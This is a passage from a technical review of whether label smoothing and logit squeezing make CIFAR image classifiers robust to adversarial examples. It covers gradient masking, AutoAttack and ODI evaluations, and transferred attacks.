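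None of these studies ran the decisive test, which is to attack a network trained with Shafahi and colleagues' recipe using AutoAttack or ODI. Shafahi and colleagues' paper came out before both attacks, and neither Summers and Dinneen nor Fu and colleagues attacked a network trained with the recipe. The lowest accuracy in these papers for squeezing with heavy noise at 8/255 is 40.94%, compared with the 44.04% Croce and Hein report for standard adversarial training under the full AutoAttack, which is a tougher test.

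### How much would AutoAttack settle?

AutoAttack would be the obvious next test for that network. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as still a popular benchmark in July 2026 and attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and diverse attacks. The test could refute the claim if the network scored low, but it could not prove it.

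In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small image-denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. They froze the classifier and trained the denoiser on adversarial images, for at most one pass over the data and with tiny weight updates. The trained denoiser changes images very little, so accuracy on unaltered images hardly drops. Gradient attacks on the combined network mostly fail, even though nothing in the denoiser obviously blocks gradients.

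One test used a classifier that had already been adversarially trained at a limit of 2/255. On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the combined network had 95.2% accuracy without an attack. At a limit of 8/255, AutoAttack's gradient-based components together lowered this only to 92.4%. Square Attack lowered it to 41.0%, which is also the result for the full AutoAttack.

Boytsov and colleagues then designed an adaptive attack, which exploits how this particular defence works. Because the front end barely alters the image, they computed adversarial examples on the classifier alone and fed them to the complete network, which classified 15.2% of them correctly. AutoAttack's estimate of robustness was therefore at least 26 percentage points too high for this network, which has no randomness in it.

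The error grew when Boytsov and colleagues combined three such networks into an ensemble that picks one at random for each query. They tested it with AutoAttack's version for randomised defences, which averages gradients over 20 queries, and added Square Attack. Square Attack keeps a change to the image if it makes the network's scores worse. With a randomly chosen network, the scores also vary from one query to the next, so they no longer show which changes helped. The ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy (±2.5 points) against this combination and 18.2% (±3.6) against the adaptive attack. RobustBench excludes randomised networks, but researchers can still run AutoAttack on one and get a misleading figure.

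None of these networks relies on small logits, so they aren't direct evidence about label smoothing or logit squeezing, but they do weaken the argument from restarts. With such a front end, an 18-layer ResNet with no adversarial training of its own kept 88% accuracy under 50-step PGD with five restarts. Its accuracy fell to 0% when Boytsov and colleagues took the gradients from the classifier alone.

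## Why does projected gradient descent fail on these networks?

PGD fails on label-smoothed networks mostly because it searches in the wrong places. Fu and colleagues' network kept 75% accuracy after twenty steps of PGD, yet ODI found adversarial examples for nearly every image within the same perturbation limit. So the gradients must point the attack in the wrong directions. It is less clear why small logits have this effect, and no explanation so far accounts for all the measurements.

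### Gradient masking

A network masks its gradients if they give an attack no useful guidance towards adversarial examples that exist within the permitted range. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and attacks adapted to masked gradients broke six of those completely and one partially.

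Athalye and colleagues use a narrower term, obfuscated gradients, for defences whose design makes masking inevitable, and they describe three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, for example because the defence includes an operation with no derivative. Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the network or its input, so a single gradient can differ a lot from the average. Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as feeding a network's output back into it many times.

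Label smoothing isn't designed to do any of this. It changes the network's weights but not its layers, and it adds no randomness or extra loop. But Athalye and colleagues also mention that networks can learn weights that break gradient descent, for instance because their gradients point the wrong way. If label smoothing masks gradients, it probably does so in this way.

### Vanishing gradients in defensive distillation

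Defensive distillation is a clear case of masking caused by the size of the logits. During training, its softmax divides every logit by a temperature $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

After training, the temperature goes back to 1 but the weights stay the same. Suppose the training temperature $T$ is 100. During training, the network needs logits of 200, 100 and 0 to give the earlier cat picture probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 1, the same logits give dog a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-44}$ and cat a probability so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1.

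Every term of the cross-entropy gradient is then almost zero, and rounding can make it exactly zero. An attacker can get around this by dividing the logits by 100 before the softmax. An attacker can also skip the softmax and follow the difference between logits, as Carlini and Wagner did when they broke the defence.

Label smoothing does the opposite to the logits. At $\alpha = 0.9$ the true class has a probability of about 0.19, so the factor $p_y - 1$ in the gradient is about −0.81, which is far from zero. PGD uses only the signs of the logits' gradients, so it still works with gradients that may be small. Vanishing gradients are therefore not the cause, and the fix for distillation doesn't work here. Switching PGD to the margin loss, which skips the softmax, made almost no difference on Fu and colleagues' network.

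### Where cross-entropy points the attack

Small logits could mislead PGD in another way. In terms of the logit gaps $M_i = z_y - z_i$, the loss that the attack tries to raise is $\log(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-M_i})$. Its derivative with respect to $M_i$ is $-p_i$, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y)$$

Each term in the sum is the direction that closes the gap with one wrong class, weighted by the probability of that class. If one wrong class is much more probable than the rest, PGD concentrates on it. For example, if one wrong class has a gap of 5 and the other eight have gaps of 10, the first gets 95% of the weight.

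With $\alpha = 0.9$, every wrong class has a target probability of 0.09, so the attack weights all nine directions equally instead of concentrating on one class. It becomes only slightly more focused as it continues. Even when the logit of one wrong class has caught up with that of the true class and the other logit gaps are still at their target of 0.75, that wrong class gets only 21% of the weight.

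The margin loss puts all the weight on the leading rival, so if the explanation is right, its advantage over cross-entropy should grow as the smoothing gets heavier. Shafahi and colleagues attacked each network with both losses, so their results allow a rough test. The table covers their label-smoothed networks with noise of 30 brightness steps and 160,000 training iterations. The middle column is calculated from the target gap, assuming that only the leading rival has moved.

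| α | Leading rival's share of the weight as it catches up | Further drop in accuracy with the margin loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 84% | −1.9 |
| 0.5 | 58% | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 30% | 1.5 |
| 0.95 | 16% | 13.3 |

The trend is in the expected direction, although most of it comes from one network. Another network with the same $\alpha$ of 0.95 but less noise (20 brightness steps) lost only 1.7 points when the loss changed, so heavy smoothing evidently doesn't always make cross-entropy a poor guide for the attack.

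Cross-entropy is also a slightly weaker attack loss on networks without this problem. Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, ran Auto-PGD on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and measured 70.28% accuracy with cross-entropy and 68.23% with DLR. Using cross-entropy to initialise the attack and DLR for the rest left 67.67%, while the reverse order left 69.55%. A loss that targets many classes at once may be good enough for choosing the initial direction but less effective in the later steps.

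None of this explains the 75% figure. On Fu and colleagues' network, the margin loss lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. One possible reason is that the wrong classes' logits are all close to −0.07, so the highest of them might change from one step to the next. But MultiTargeted avoids this problem and still left 25% accuracy, so something must misdirect the attack even when its target is fixed.

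### Imbalanced gradients

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, looked at the two halves of the margin loss separately. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x z_{\max} + \nabla_x(-z_y)$$

where $z_{\max}$ is the highest logit among the wrong classes. The first half raises the rival and the second lowers the true class. If the halves disagree about a pixel, the larger one decides which way the pixel moves, and that may be the wrong way.

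They illustrate this with a single-number input that starts at 0 and that the attacker may move anywhere from −2 to 2. At 0, the true class's logit falls steeply as the input increases, while the rival class's logit rises gently as the input decreases. The attack follows the steeper slope to 2, where the true class still has the higher logit, and so misses the adversarial example at −2, where the rival's logit is higher.

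To measure this in a real network, Ma and colleagues take only the colour values on which the two halves disagree. They add up the absolute combined gradient where the rival's half is larger ($r_1$) and, separately, where the true class's half is larger ($r_2$). The gradient imbalance ratio is then

$$\mathrm{GIR} = \max\left\{\frac{r_1}{r_2},\, \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right\}$$

A ratio of 1 means neither half dominates overall. Adding label smoothing with a strength of 0.5 to ordinary training raised the ratio sharply. Ma and colleagues suggest that smoothing pushes the logits of all the wrong classes towards the same value, and so shrinks their gradients.

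A calculation for the smoothed network supports the idea that the true class's logit takes over. If the ten logits always sum to zero, the gradients of the nine wrong logits add up to $-\nabla_x z_y$. Putting the target probabilities into the cross-entropy gradient then gives

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = -\alpha\,\nabla_x z_y$$

At that point, PGD on cross-entropy only lowers the true class's logit, $z_y$. This can still work, because some wrong class must have a higher logit once $z_y$ drops below zero. But a wrong class can also overtake the true class while $z_y$ is still positive, and the attack does not search for such a class.

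If the gradient of $z_{\max}$ is small, the margin loss follows nearly the same path. MultiTargeted does too, because changing the target changes only the smaller term in the gradient. This would explain why cross-entropy and the margin loss gave almost identical results on Fu and colleagues' network. It would also explain ODI's success, because ODI begins by following random mixtures of the logits that give the true class no special role.

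It is harder to establish whether this happens in practice. Ma and colleagues designed an attack called Margin Decomposition, which spends its first 20 steps on one half of the margin loss and the remaining 80 on the full loss. It alternates between the halves from restart to restart. On a network with the same architecture as Fu and colleagues', trained with label smoothing but no adversarial examples, accuracy was 10.86% under PGD and 0.00% under Margin Decomposition. However, Margin Decomposition also starts each stage with steps of 16 brightness levels, while Ma and colleagues' PGD used a fixed step of 0.8. Larger steps alone can greatly reduce a smoothed network's accuracy, so the result doesn't show that splitting the loss caused the difference.

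Another of their experiments changed only the loss. They ran 20-step PGD with the same step size on several adversarially trained networks, three of which had also used smoothed or altered labels. On the networks with high imbalance ratios, raising $z_{\max}$ alone fooled the network more often than the full margin loss did. On a standard adversarially trained network it did worse, as one would expect from a loss that leaves out half the information. This is good evidence that imbalance can mislead PGD. (Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, also examine label smoothing as a possible cause of masking in adversarial training.)

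Even on those networks, splitting the loss may not be necessary, because an attack can apparently overcome the imbalance by moving far enough. On one of them, MultiTargeted with small steps left accuracy at 66.30%, while the targeted version of Margin Decomposition left it at 37.54%. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, which doesn't split the loss but takes large steps at first, left it at 37.53%.

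Fu and colleagues thought that blaming imbalanced gradients alone was too absolute, and complained that an early version of the paper didn't explain how label smoothing causes them. The current version offers a mechanism. But the obvious experiment is missing, which would be to repeat the 20-step attack on a network like theirs with the same small steps and a single start, changing only $z_{\max}$ by raising it.

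### Starting points and local maxima

Fu and colleagues offer another explanation, also using an input of a single number. They plot the logits of the true class and one rival class as two curves, for a network with smoothing and one without. The smoothed network's curves are flatter and cross at points further apart. An attack that lowers the true class's logit moves left and reaches the edge of the permitted range before it reaches a crossing.

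The example shows how such an attack could fail, but it leaves the most important step unexplained. Label smoothing must change the shapes of the curves as well as flatten them, because flattening both by the same factor would leave the crossings where they were. The example also suggests that adversarial examples become rarer within the permitted range, but ODI found one for almost every image. Fu and colleagues admit that they do not know why label smoothing changes the network in this way.

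When Fu and colleagues started Carlini and Wagner's attack from a black image instead of the original photograph, the smoothed network's accuracy was 29 points lower. The set of permitted images was the same both times, so the difference must come from the search. The black image is far outside the permitted range, so the attack moves towards the photograph instead of away from it. For a network trained with TRADES, accuracy differed little between the two starts (52.73% and 51.29%). Fu and colleagues used only one setting of the attack's trade-off between perturbation size and loss, so a better-tuned version might have lowered accuracy further from either start.

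The attack seems to get stuck near the original photograph. That would also fit the effect of step size, since large steps can carry the image out of a region where the gradients point the wrong way. Fu and colleagues describe the attack as converging to a local suboptimum, a point where no small step raises the loss but the image is still correctly classified.

Mosbach and colleagues looked for such traps by moving the image by different amounts along two random patterns of +1 and −1 over the pixels and plotting the cross-entropy loss as a surface. On MNIST, the surfaces for networks with clean logit pairing and logit squeezing had many local maxima. On CIFAR-10, the network with logit squeezing had them around only some of the eight test images they plotted, although their strongest attack reduced its accuracy to 1.7%. Local maxima in these plots therefore can't be the whole explanation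 for CIFAR-10.

They also attacked individual MNIST images from 10,000 random starts each and recorded the final losses. A loss above $-\ln 0.1$, about 2.3, guarantees an error, because the true class then has probability below 0.1 and one of the other nine must be more probable. For some images, the attack reached that loss only from a good starting point. The loss surface of a network with clean logit pairing evidently has many separate peaks, most of them too low to help an attacker.

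A bumpy loss surface doesn't prove that a network is weak, either. One of their MNIST networks, trained with Kannan and colleagues' adversarial logit pairing, had a local maximum at the original image but kept 88.9% accuracy against PGD with 10,000 restarts. All of these plots show networks with logit pairing or squeezing, so they are only indirect evidence about label smoothing.

### What the checks for masking can detect

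Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking. The table sets them against results for networks with small logits.

| Warning sign | Results |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks do more damage than multi-step attacks | Present in Fu and colleagues' smoothed network: 67.17% accuracy under FGSM, 74.83% under 20-step PGD |
| Attacks without gradients do more damage than gradient attacks | Present in Summers and Dinneen's smoothed network: 8.9% under SPSA, 34.4% under 20-step PGD |
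| Unlimited perturbations don't reduce accuracy to zero | Absent in Shafahi and colleagues' squeezed network |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | No results |
| Raising the perturbation limit doesn't lower accuracy | Present in Goibert and Dohmatob's smoothed LeNet: 14.0% at a limit of 0.05, 13.6% at 0.4 |

The label-smoothed networks show several signs of gradient masking. The evidence is less clear for the squeezed network. Shafahi and colleagues ran their own checks only on that network, not on any with label smoothing, and took the results as evidence against masking.

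Their check with unlimited perturbations can detect an attack that makes no progress, as happens when the gradients are zero. It is little help in detecting an attack that starts in a poor direction, because PGD has plenty of room to recover when perturbations are unlimited.

Restarts are good at revealing a surface with many separate peaks, since different starts lead to different peaks. They are much less useful if the gradients from every start point in the same wrong direction. Ma and colleagues say that neither random restarts nor momentum, which carries over part of each step into the next, easily overcomes imbalanced gradients. Shafahi and colleagues' nine restarts lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points, which is therefore evidence against many scattered peaks but not against masking in general.

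Shafahi and colleagues also plotted the loss around eight images, moving each by up to 10 brightness steps along two random patterns. The surfaces didn't look convoluted, but random patterns barely change the logit gaps, so the plots cover directions that an attacker would hardly use. Mosbach and colleagues' plots show that a squeezed network can have smooth loss surfaces around some images and still have almost no robustness.

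In a second set of plots, Shafahi and colleagues replaced one random direction with the sign of the cross-entropy gradient. The loss changed a lot along that direction and very little along the random one, which they took as proof that the network doesn't mask its gradients. The plots do show that the gradient at the original image carries some information, but they don't show whether another direction would have been better. In Ma and colleagues' one-dimensional example, the attack also follows a gradient that raises the loss at first.

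Plotting the loss along the gradient direction can still expose some kinds of gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) compares these plots for different networks. The loss rises quickly and stays high in an undefended network, but in a network with masked gradients it rises sharply close to the image and then falls very quickly, so a large step can jump over the peak.

Passing every check would not rule out gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues warned that their five signs might miss some cases, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) confirmed this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* with a counterexample from defences that inject random noise into the network. They object to treating the list as a sufficient test, which is roughly how Shafahi and colleagues used the parts of it they tried.

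*Gradient Masking of Label Smoothing in Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Bae and Yoon, 2021) rates the strength of adversarial examples and the robustness of a network with a metric based on the curvature of the loss surface, instead of accuracy under attack. A robust network's loss surface has little curvature, meaning that its gradient changes slowly as the image changes. The paper also adds a test for obfuscated gradients based on the black-box warning sign, which is that attacks without gradients do better than attacks with them.

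On CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets, the measured performance of some false defences was up to 32% lower than under earlier metrics. Lee and colleagues conclude that label smoothing with Gaussian noise does not make a network more robust, which contradicts Shafahi and colleagues' claim for the same combination. Curvature is only indirect evidence of robustness, though, because a linear classifier can be easy to fool even though its logits have no curvature. Low curvature mainly means that a gradient attack's result is more trustworthy, so the black-box test is an important addition to the metric.

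## Do the defences stop attacks transferred from another network?

Label smoothing stopped most transferred attacks in one CIFAR-10 study and almost none in another. Summers and Dinneen computed adversarial images on an ordinary network, and their label-smoothed network classified 66.7% of them correctly. In the corresponding test by Fu and colleagues, the figure was 8.15%. Shafahi and colleagues reported up to about 73%, but they computed their attacks on an adversarially trained network, and such attacks do comparatively little harm even to undefended networks.

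### What a transferred attack tests

In a transferred attack, the substitute network is the source and the network under attack is the target. The attacker usually may not query the target while computing the attack (*Defense That Attacks*, 2025). Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum consider this the most realistic kind of attack, because a company can keep its network's weights secret and limit queries (*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2025).

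A transferred attack uses the gradients of a source network instead of the target's, so unhelpful gradients in the target don't weaken it. This makes it a good check on label-smoothed networks, where PGD using the target's own gradients tends to search in the wrong places. But its success depends on how well the source's gradients suit the target.

The linear approximation behind $\epsilon_L$ gives a rough idea of how well they need to match. For the target, let $d = \nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y$, where $j$ is a wrong class. An FGSM-style step that follows the source's gradient $g$ closes the target's logit gap by about

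$$\epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(g)^T d \;\leq\; \epsilon\,\lVert d \rVert_1$$

The right side is the amount by which the best white-box step would reduce the gap. If all entries of $d$ have the same size, and $g$ and $d$ have the same sign for a share $q$ of the colour values, the transferred step reduces the gap by $2q-1$ times that amount. At $q = 0.5$, the share expected by chance, it does not reduce the gap.

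The match doesn't have to be much better than chance if the network's $\epsilon_L$ is small. When $\epsilon_L$ is 0.005, a limit of 8/255 is more than six times $\epsilon_L$, so 58% agreement is enough to fool the network. When $\epsilon_L$ is 0.05, even complete agreement is not enough at the same limit.

A transferred attack can fail because fooling the target network takes a larger perturbation, or because the source network was a poor match for the target. Only the first counts as robustness, since an attacker can look for a better source network.

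### How much the source matters

Fenaux and colleagues ran nine transferred attacks on 12 ordinary and 66 defended CIFAR-10 networks at the 8/255 limit. They generated the attacks on ordinary networks and on the least robust, median and most robust of their defended networks, as ranked by AutoAttack. The table shows the targets' accuracy, averaged over the nine attacks.

| Target | No attack | Ordinary sources | Least robust defended source | Median defended source | Most robust defended source |
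|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.02% | 22.59% | 79.30% | 73.17% | 71.79% |
| Defended | 87.72% | 85.18% | 80.57% | 78.72% | 79.45% |

Attacks computed on ordinary source networks sharply reduce the accuracy of ordinary targets but barely affect defended ones. AutoAttack alone, without the weaker attacks included in the averages, left ordinary targets with 3.43% accuracy and defended ones with 86.13% when computed on ordinary sources. Attacks computed on defended sources did far less damage to ordinary targets but somewhat more to defended ones. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that attackers do best when the source and target are both defended or both ordinary, and that it matters little how robust a defended source is.

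The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues fits this pattern, since examples from an adversarially trained copy lowered its accuracy much more than examples from an ordinary one. *RobustBlack* (2024) likewise found that attacks on an ordinary 50-layer ResNet worked better when the source was also non-robust, with an average success rate 35.19 percentage points higher than for attacks from robust sources. On robust targets, attacks from robust sources worked better. The paper's explanation is that an attack on a robust source has to exploit weaknesses that adversarial training leaves open, and other robust networks share those weaknesses.

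The rule has exceptions. One of the nine attacks, LGV, first trains its source further at a high learning rate, which may undo the source's robustness. Starting from the median and most robust defended sources, LGV cut the accuracy of ordinary targets to 8.11% and 4.52%, respectively. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) found that sources with very mild adversarial training transferred better than ordinary ones when the attack aimed for a chosen wrong class. So an attacker can also use defended sources against a network with no adversarial training, and a test with only one source of each kind may miss the most harmful one.

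### Two opposite results for label smoothing

Summers and Dinneen trained networks with five methods and tested every combination of source and target, generating the attacks with 10-step PGD on the source. Two of the five methods add logit regularisation to adversarial training. One is Kannan and colleagues' adversarial logit pairing, and the other is Summers and Dinneen's own combination of logit pairing, label smoothing, mixup and a penalty on the logits. Each row of the table is a target and each column a source.

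| Target | Ordinary source | Label smoothing | Adversarial training | Logit pairing | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.8% | 32.0% | 75.1% | 73.9% | 67.3% |
| Label smoothing | 66.7% | 67.3% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 67.6% |
| Adversarial training | 69.8% | 69.1% | 58.0% | 57.9% | 55.7% |
| Logit pairing | 69.4% | 68.8% | 60.8% | 59.3% | 56.4% |
| Combination | 71.5% | 70.9% | 60.5% | 59.4% | 54.3% |

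Label smoothing raised accuracy by 40 points against attacks transferred from an ordinary network, almost to the level of adversarial training. It added only half a point when the attacks came from an adversarially trained network. Summers and Dinneen emphasise each method's lowest accuracy, which is 66.7% for label smoothing and at most 56.4% for any other method. However, the smoothed network also has higher accuracy on unaltered images. Attacks from the ordinary network lowered its accuracy by 20 points, compared with only 6 for the adversarially trained network.

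They suspected that label smoothing resists transferred attacks because it makes adversarial examples hard to find, which is also why it does well under short white-box attacks. To check, they lengthened the attack to 1,000 steps and used a second label-smoothed network as the source. The target's accuracy fell only from 67.3% to 60.8%, whereas a 1,000-step white-box attack left accuracy at 7.2%. They concluded that label smoothing is still useful as a defence against transferred attacks.

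Their explanation can't account for the result when the source is an ordinary network, though. PGD then searches the ordinary network, where it easily finds adversarial examples, so the difficulty of searching the smoothed network is irrelevant.

Mismatched gradients don't explain it well either. Examples from the smoothed source reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 32.0%, while examples from the ordinary source left the smoothed network's accuracy at 66.7%. In the linear approximation, the signs of the two networks' gradients agree equally often whichever network is the source. The asymmetry therefore suggests that this smoothed network needed larger perturbations in the directions that fool ordinary networks. That resistance would be limited, since the long white-box attack found other directions that worked on most images.

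Fu and colleagues found no such resistance to multi-step attacks. On adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary network, their $\alpha = 0.9$ network had 50.31% accuracy under FGSM, 8.15% under PGD and 9.23% under Carlini and Wagner's attack. The two adversarially trained networks had between 84.75% and 88.63%. The $\alpha = 0.9$ network had about 75% accuracy under white-box PGD, so that attack must have missed many adversarial examples. Fu and colleagues infer that label smoothing leaves these examples in place but changes the direction of the gradient so that it usually no longer leads to them.

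In both papers, a defended network was, oddly, more accurate on transferred adversarial examples than on unaltered images. The network trained with TRADES scored 86.11% to 88.63% on the three sets of transferred examples and 84.92% on unaltered images. Summers and Dinneen's combination scored 71.5% on examples from an ordinary source network and 68.5% without an attack. Neither paper explains this. The researchers may have used different training runs, or different sets of images, for the two measurements. An error of a few points would not affect the disagreement over label smoothing, which is 58 points.

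### What could explain the difference

| | Summers and Dinneen | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-34-10 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images, without and with smoothing | 87.4%, 86.9% | 95.44%, 94.74% |
| Smoothing strength | not stated | α = 0.9 |
| Limit (brightness steps) | 7.65 | 8 |
| PGD on the source | 10 steps of size 2 | number of steps not stated |
| Accuracy of an ordinary target | 26.8% | not tested |
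| Accuracy of the smoothed target | 66.7% | 8.15% |

The perturbation limits differ by less than 5%, which is far too little to explain the gap. The loss function is also unlikely to be the cause, because Fu and colleagues got nearly the same result with PGD as with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses the margin loss.

The strength of the source attack is a more plausible explanation. Summers and Dinneen's examples left an ordinary target with 26.8% accuracy, whereas AutoAttack examples left Fenaux and colleagues' ordinary targets with 3.43%. A stronger attack on the same source might have lowered the smoothed network's accuracy considerably. Summers and Dinneen did lengthen the attack, but they report the 1,000-step result only for a label-smoothed source, the kind of network that is hard to attack with PGD.

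Architecture and training could matter too. Summers and Dinneen's ordinary network was about eight points less accurate on unaltered images than Fu and colleagues', and networks that have learned the task less well may have less similar gradients. Size alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Fu and colleagues' network was larger, and Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks are less vulnerable to transferred attacks. None of this explains the 40 points that label smoothing added within Summers and Dinneen's study, where the source, attack and architecture were the same for both targets.

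Smoothing strength is the hardest factor to assess, because Summers and Dinneen don't state the strength they used. Even if their value was lower than 0.9, it isn't obvious why more smoothing should remove the protection. Chance differences between training runs are another possible explanation, because each study gives one figure per combination.

Neither group changed these factors one at a time. Fu and colleagues also did not test an undefended target, so their 8.15% has no baseline. Fenaux and colleagues' results suggest that an undefended modern network would keep close to the same accuracy, but this comparison is rough because they used different attacks and source networks.

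### The 73% from an adversarially trained source

Shafahi and colleagues claimed that label smoothing with noise achieved more than 73% accuracy under transferred attacks, compared with 64% for adversarial training. They computed 7-step PGD and FGSM examples on a public adversarially trained network and tested their own networks on them. The table shows the runs with 160,000 training iterations under PGD on cross-entropy without a random start, the most effective attack on these networks.

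| Method | Noise | Unaltered images | Transferred PGD | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 30 | 90.64% | 67.83% | 22.8 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.5 | 30 | 90.58% | 67.91% | 22.7 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.8 | 30 | 90.83% | 67.85% | 23.0 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.95 | 20 | 92.88% | 71.58% | 21.3 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.95 | 30 | 90.70% | 68.33% | 22.4 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.95 | 40 | 87.81% | 63.99% | 23.8 |
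| Squeezing, β = 10 | 20 | 92.68% | 70.75% | 21.9 |
| Squeezing, β = 10 | 30 | 90.49% | 67.05% | 23.4 |

The 73% is for an attack with a random start and the margin loss, two changes that made the attack slightly weaker. Under the attack in the table, the same kind of network keeps just under 72%.

The figure for adversarial training comes from Mądry and colleagues' paper, where both source and target were adversarially trained. Transferred attacks do the most damage to an adversarially trained network when the source matches it in this way. Shafahi and colleagues' own targets had no adversarial training, so their source did not match. Their networks therefore faced an easier test than the adversarially trained network did.

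This comparison can be misleading. In Summers and Dinneen's table, an undefended network kept 75.1% accuracy against attacks from an adversarially trained source, 17 points more than an adversarially trained network, which kept 58.0%. The ordinary networks in Fenaux and colleagues' study kept 72% to 79% on average against defended sources. An undefended version of Shafahi and colleagues' network might not reach 75%, because their study used a different architecture and slightly different limits and attacks from Summers and Dinneen's. But they didn't test one, so their 73% doesn't show that the regularisation added any robustness.

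Shafahi and colleagues' results also suggest that the regularisation itself does little to stop transferred attacks. At a noise level of 30, raising α from 0.2 to 0.95 changed accuracy under the transferred attack by only half a point, and logit squeezing did about as well as label smoothing. Every network in the table lost between 21 and 24 points compared with its accuracy on unaltered images. The adversarially trained network lost 24, falling from 87.25% to 63.39%. Most of the regularised networks' advantage over adversarial training therefore comes from their higher accuracy on unaltered images.

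Noise could still have helped, but Shafahi and colleagues did not train a CIFAR-10 network with noise alone for comparison. They did so on MNIST, where noise alone protected against transferred PGD as well as noise with label smoothing did (about 89% in both cases).

### Tests that are still missing

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to test transferred attacks specifically on label-smoothed networks. Fenaux and colleagues group their targets only as defended or undefended, so their results don't isolate label smoothing. Among the earlier papers, Goibert and Dohmatob tested only white-box attacks, as did Mosbach and colleagues. The evidence on CIFAR-10 therefore comes almost entirely from three papers. The advantage that Summers and Dinneen found with an ordinary source network shrinks to a few points on CIFAR-100.

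None of these studies reports results for logit squeezing on CIFAR-10 against attacks transferred from an ordinary source or from LGV. These are the most relevant tests, because an attacker who knew that a network had never trained on adversarial examples would probably start with one of them. Shafahi and colleagues used an ordinary source on MNIST, but they tested their squeezed CIFAR-10 networks only against attacks transferred from an adversarially trained network.

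## Do the gains appear on other datasets?

Networks trained without adversarial examples show less consistent gains on other datasets than on CIFAR-10. Label smoothing alone failed under ordinary PGD on photographs of house numbers and on handwritten digits, and two studies of CIFAR-100 report conflicting results on whether it helps. Logit squeezing with noise resisted ordinary PGD on handwritten digits, but accuracy fell to 5% under a stronger attack. The most promising image result is a CIFAR-100 network trained with logit squeezing that kept 26% accuracy after 200 PGD steps, but it was compared with a weak form of adversarial training.

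### CIFAR-100

CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but splits them into 100 classes, so each class has only 500. Three of the groups that reported gains on CIFAR-10 also trained networks on CIFAR-100.

| Study | Training | Unaltered images | PGD steps | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summers and Dinneen | ordinary | 59.1% | 5, 10, 20 | 0.1%, 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Summers and Dinneen | label smoothing | 55.0% | 5, 10, 20 | 2.3%, 0.9%, 0.2% |
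| Summers and Dinneen | adversarial | 50.2% | 5, 10, 20 | 27.2%, 23.9%, 23.6% |
| Fu and colleagues | ordinary | 81.10% | not stated | 0.03% |
| Fu and colleagues | label smoothing | 80.50% | not stated | 34.23% |
| Shafahi and colleagues | squeezing with noise, 80,000 iterations | 69.80% | 7, 20, 100, 200 | 30.68%, 22.91%, 18.69%, 18.09% |
| Shafahi and colleagues | squeezing with noise, 160,000 iterations | 70.21% | 7, 20, 100, 200 | 37.08%, 30.91%, 26.47%, 26.00% |
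| Shafahi and colleagues | adversarial, with two-step PGD | 67.94% | 7, 20, 100, 200 | 20.08%, 17.08%, 16.49%, 16.50% |

In Summers and Dinneen's study, label smoothing failed under ordinary PGD on the other dataset, and even FGSM left only 11.5% accuracy, compared with 54.7% on CIFAR-10. Smoothing also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 4.1 points, compared with half a point on CIFAR-10. Summers and Dinneen remark on the difference between the two datasets but didn't investigate its cause.

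Fu and colleagues got 34.23% with a much larger network, which was also 25 points more accurate on unaltered images. Neither group states its smoothing strength for CIFAR-100, so the labels may have differed a lot too. The higher figure is weak evidence of robustness, because Fu and colleagues ran ODI and the other stronger attacks only on CIFAR-10, where ODI reduced their smoothed network's accuracy to almost zero.

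Shafahi and colleagues used logit squeezing with β = 5 and noise of 20 brightness levels. After 200 PGD steps, their better network was 9.5 percentage points more accurate than the adversarially trained one. Its accuracy fell by only half a point over the last 100 steps, so more steps of the same attack probably wouldn't have lowered its accuracy much.

The baseline is weak because the adversarially trained network learned only from two-step PGD examples. Two-step PGD often misses the most harmful perturbations, so a network can do well on such examples without resisting a longer attack. Shafahi and colleagues themselves call two-step PGD a "weak" adversary in their CIFAR-10 experiments, where the strong one took seven steps. Summers and Dinneen's adversarially trained network was smaller than the two-step network but had 23.6% accuracy against a 20-step attack, 6.5 points more.

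The squeezed network still exceeds that 23.6%, but Shafahi and colleagues report only attacks on the cross-entropy loss for CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, attacking the margin loss lowered the accuracy of their squeezed networks by a further 2.6 to 4.1 points. A similar drop on CIFAR-100 would leave 22 or 23% after 200 steps, about level with Summers and Dinneen's adversarial training. The squeezed network would still be 20 points more accurate on unaltered images, though some of that advantage comes from its size.

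Squeezing also took less time to train, at 28.8 hours compared with 34.3 for two-step adversarial training. Seven-step training needs eight passes per update instead of three, so it would have taken roughly 90 hours. That may be why Shafahi and colleagues settled for two steps, but it means they compared squeezing with a faster but weaker version of adversarial training.

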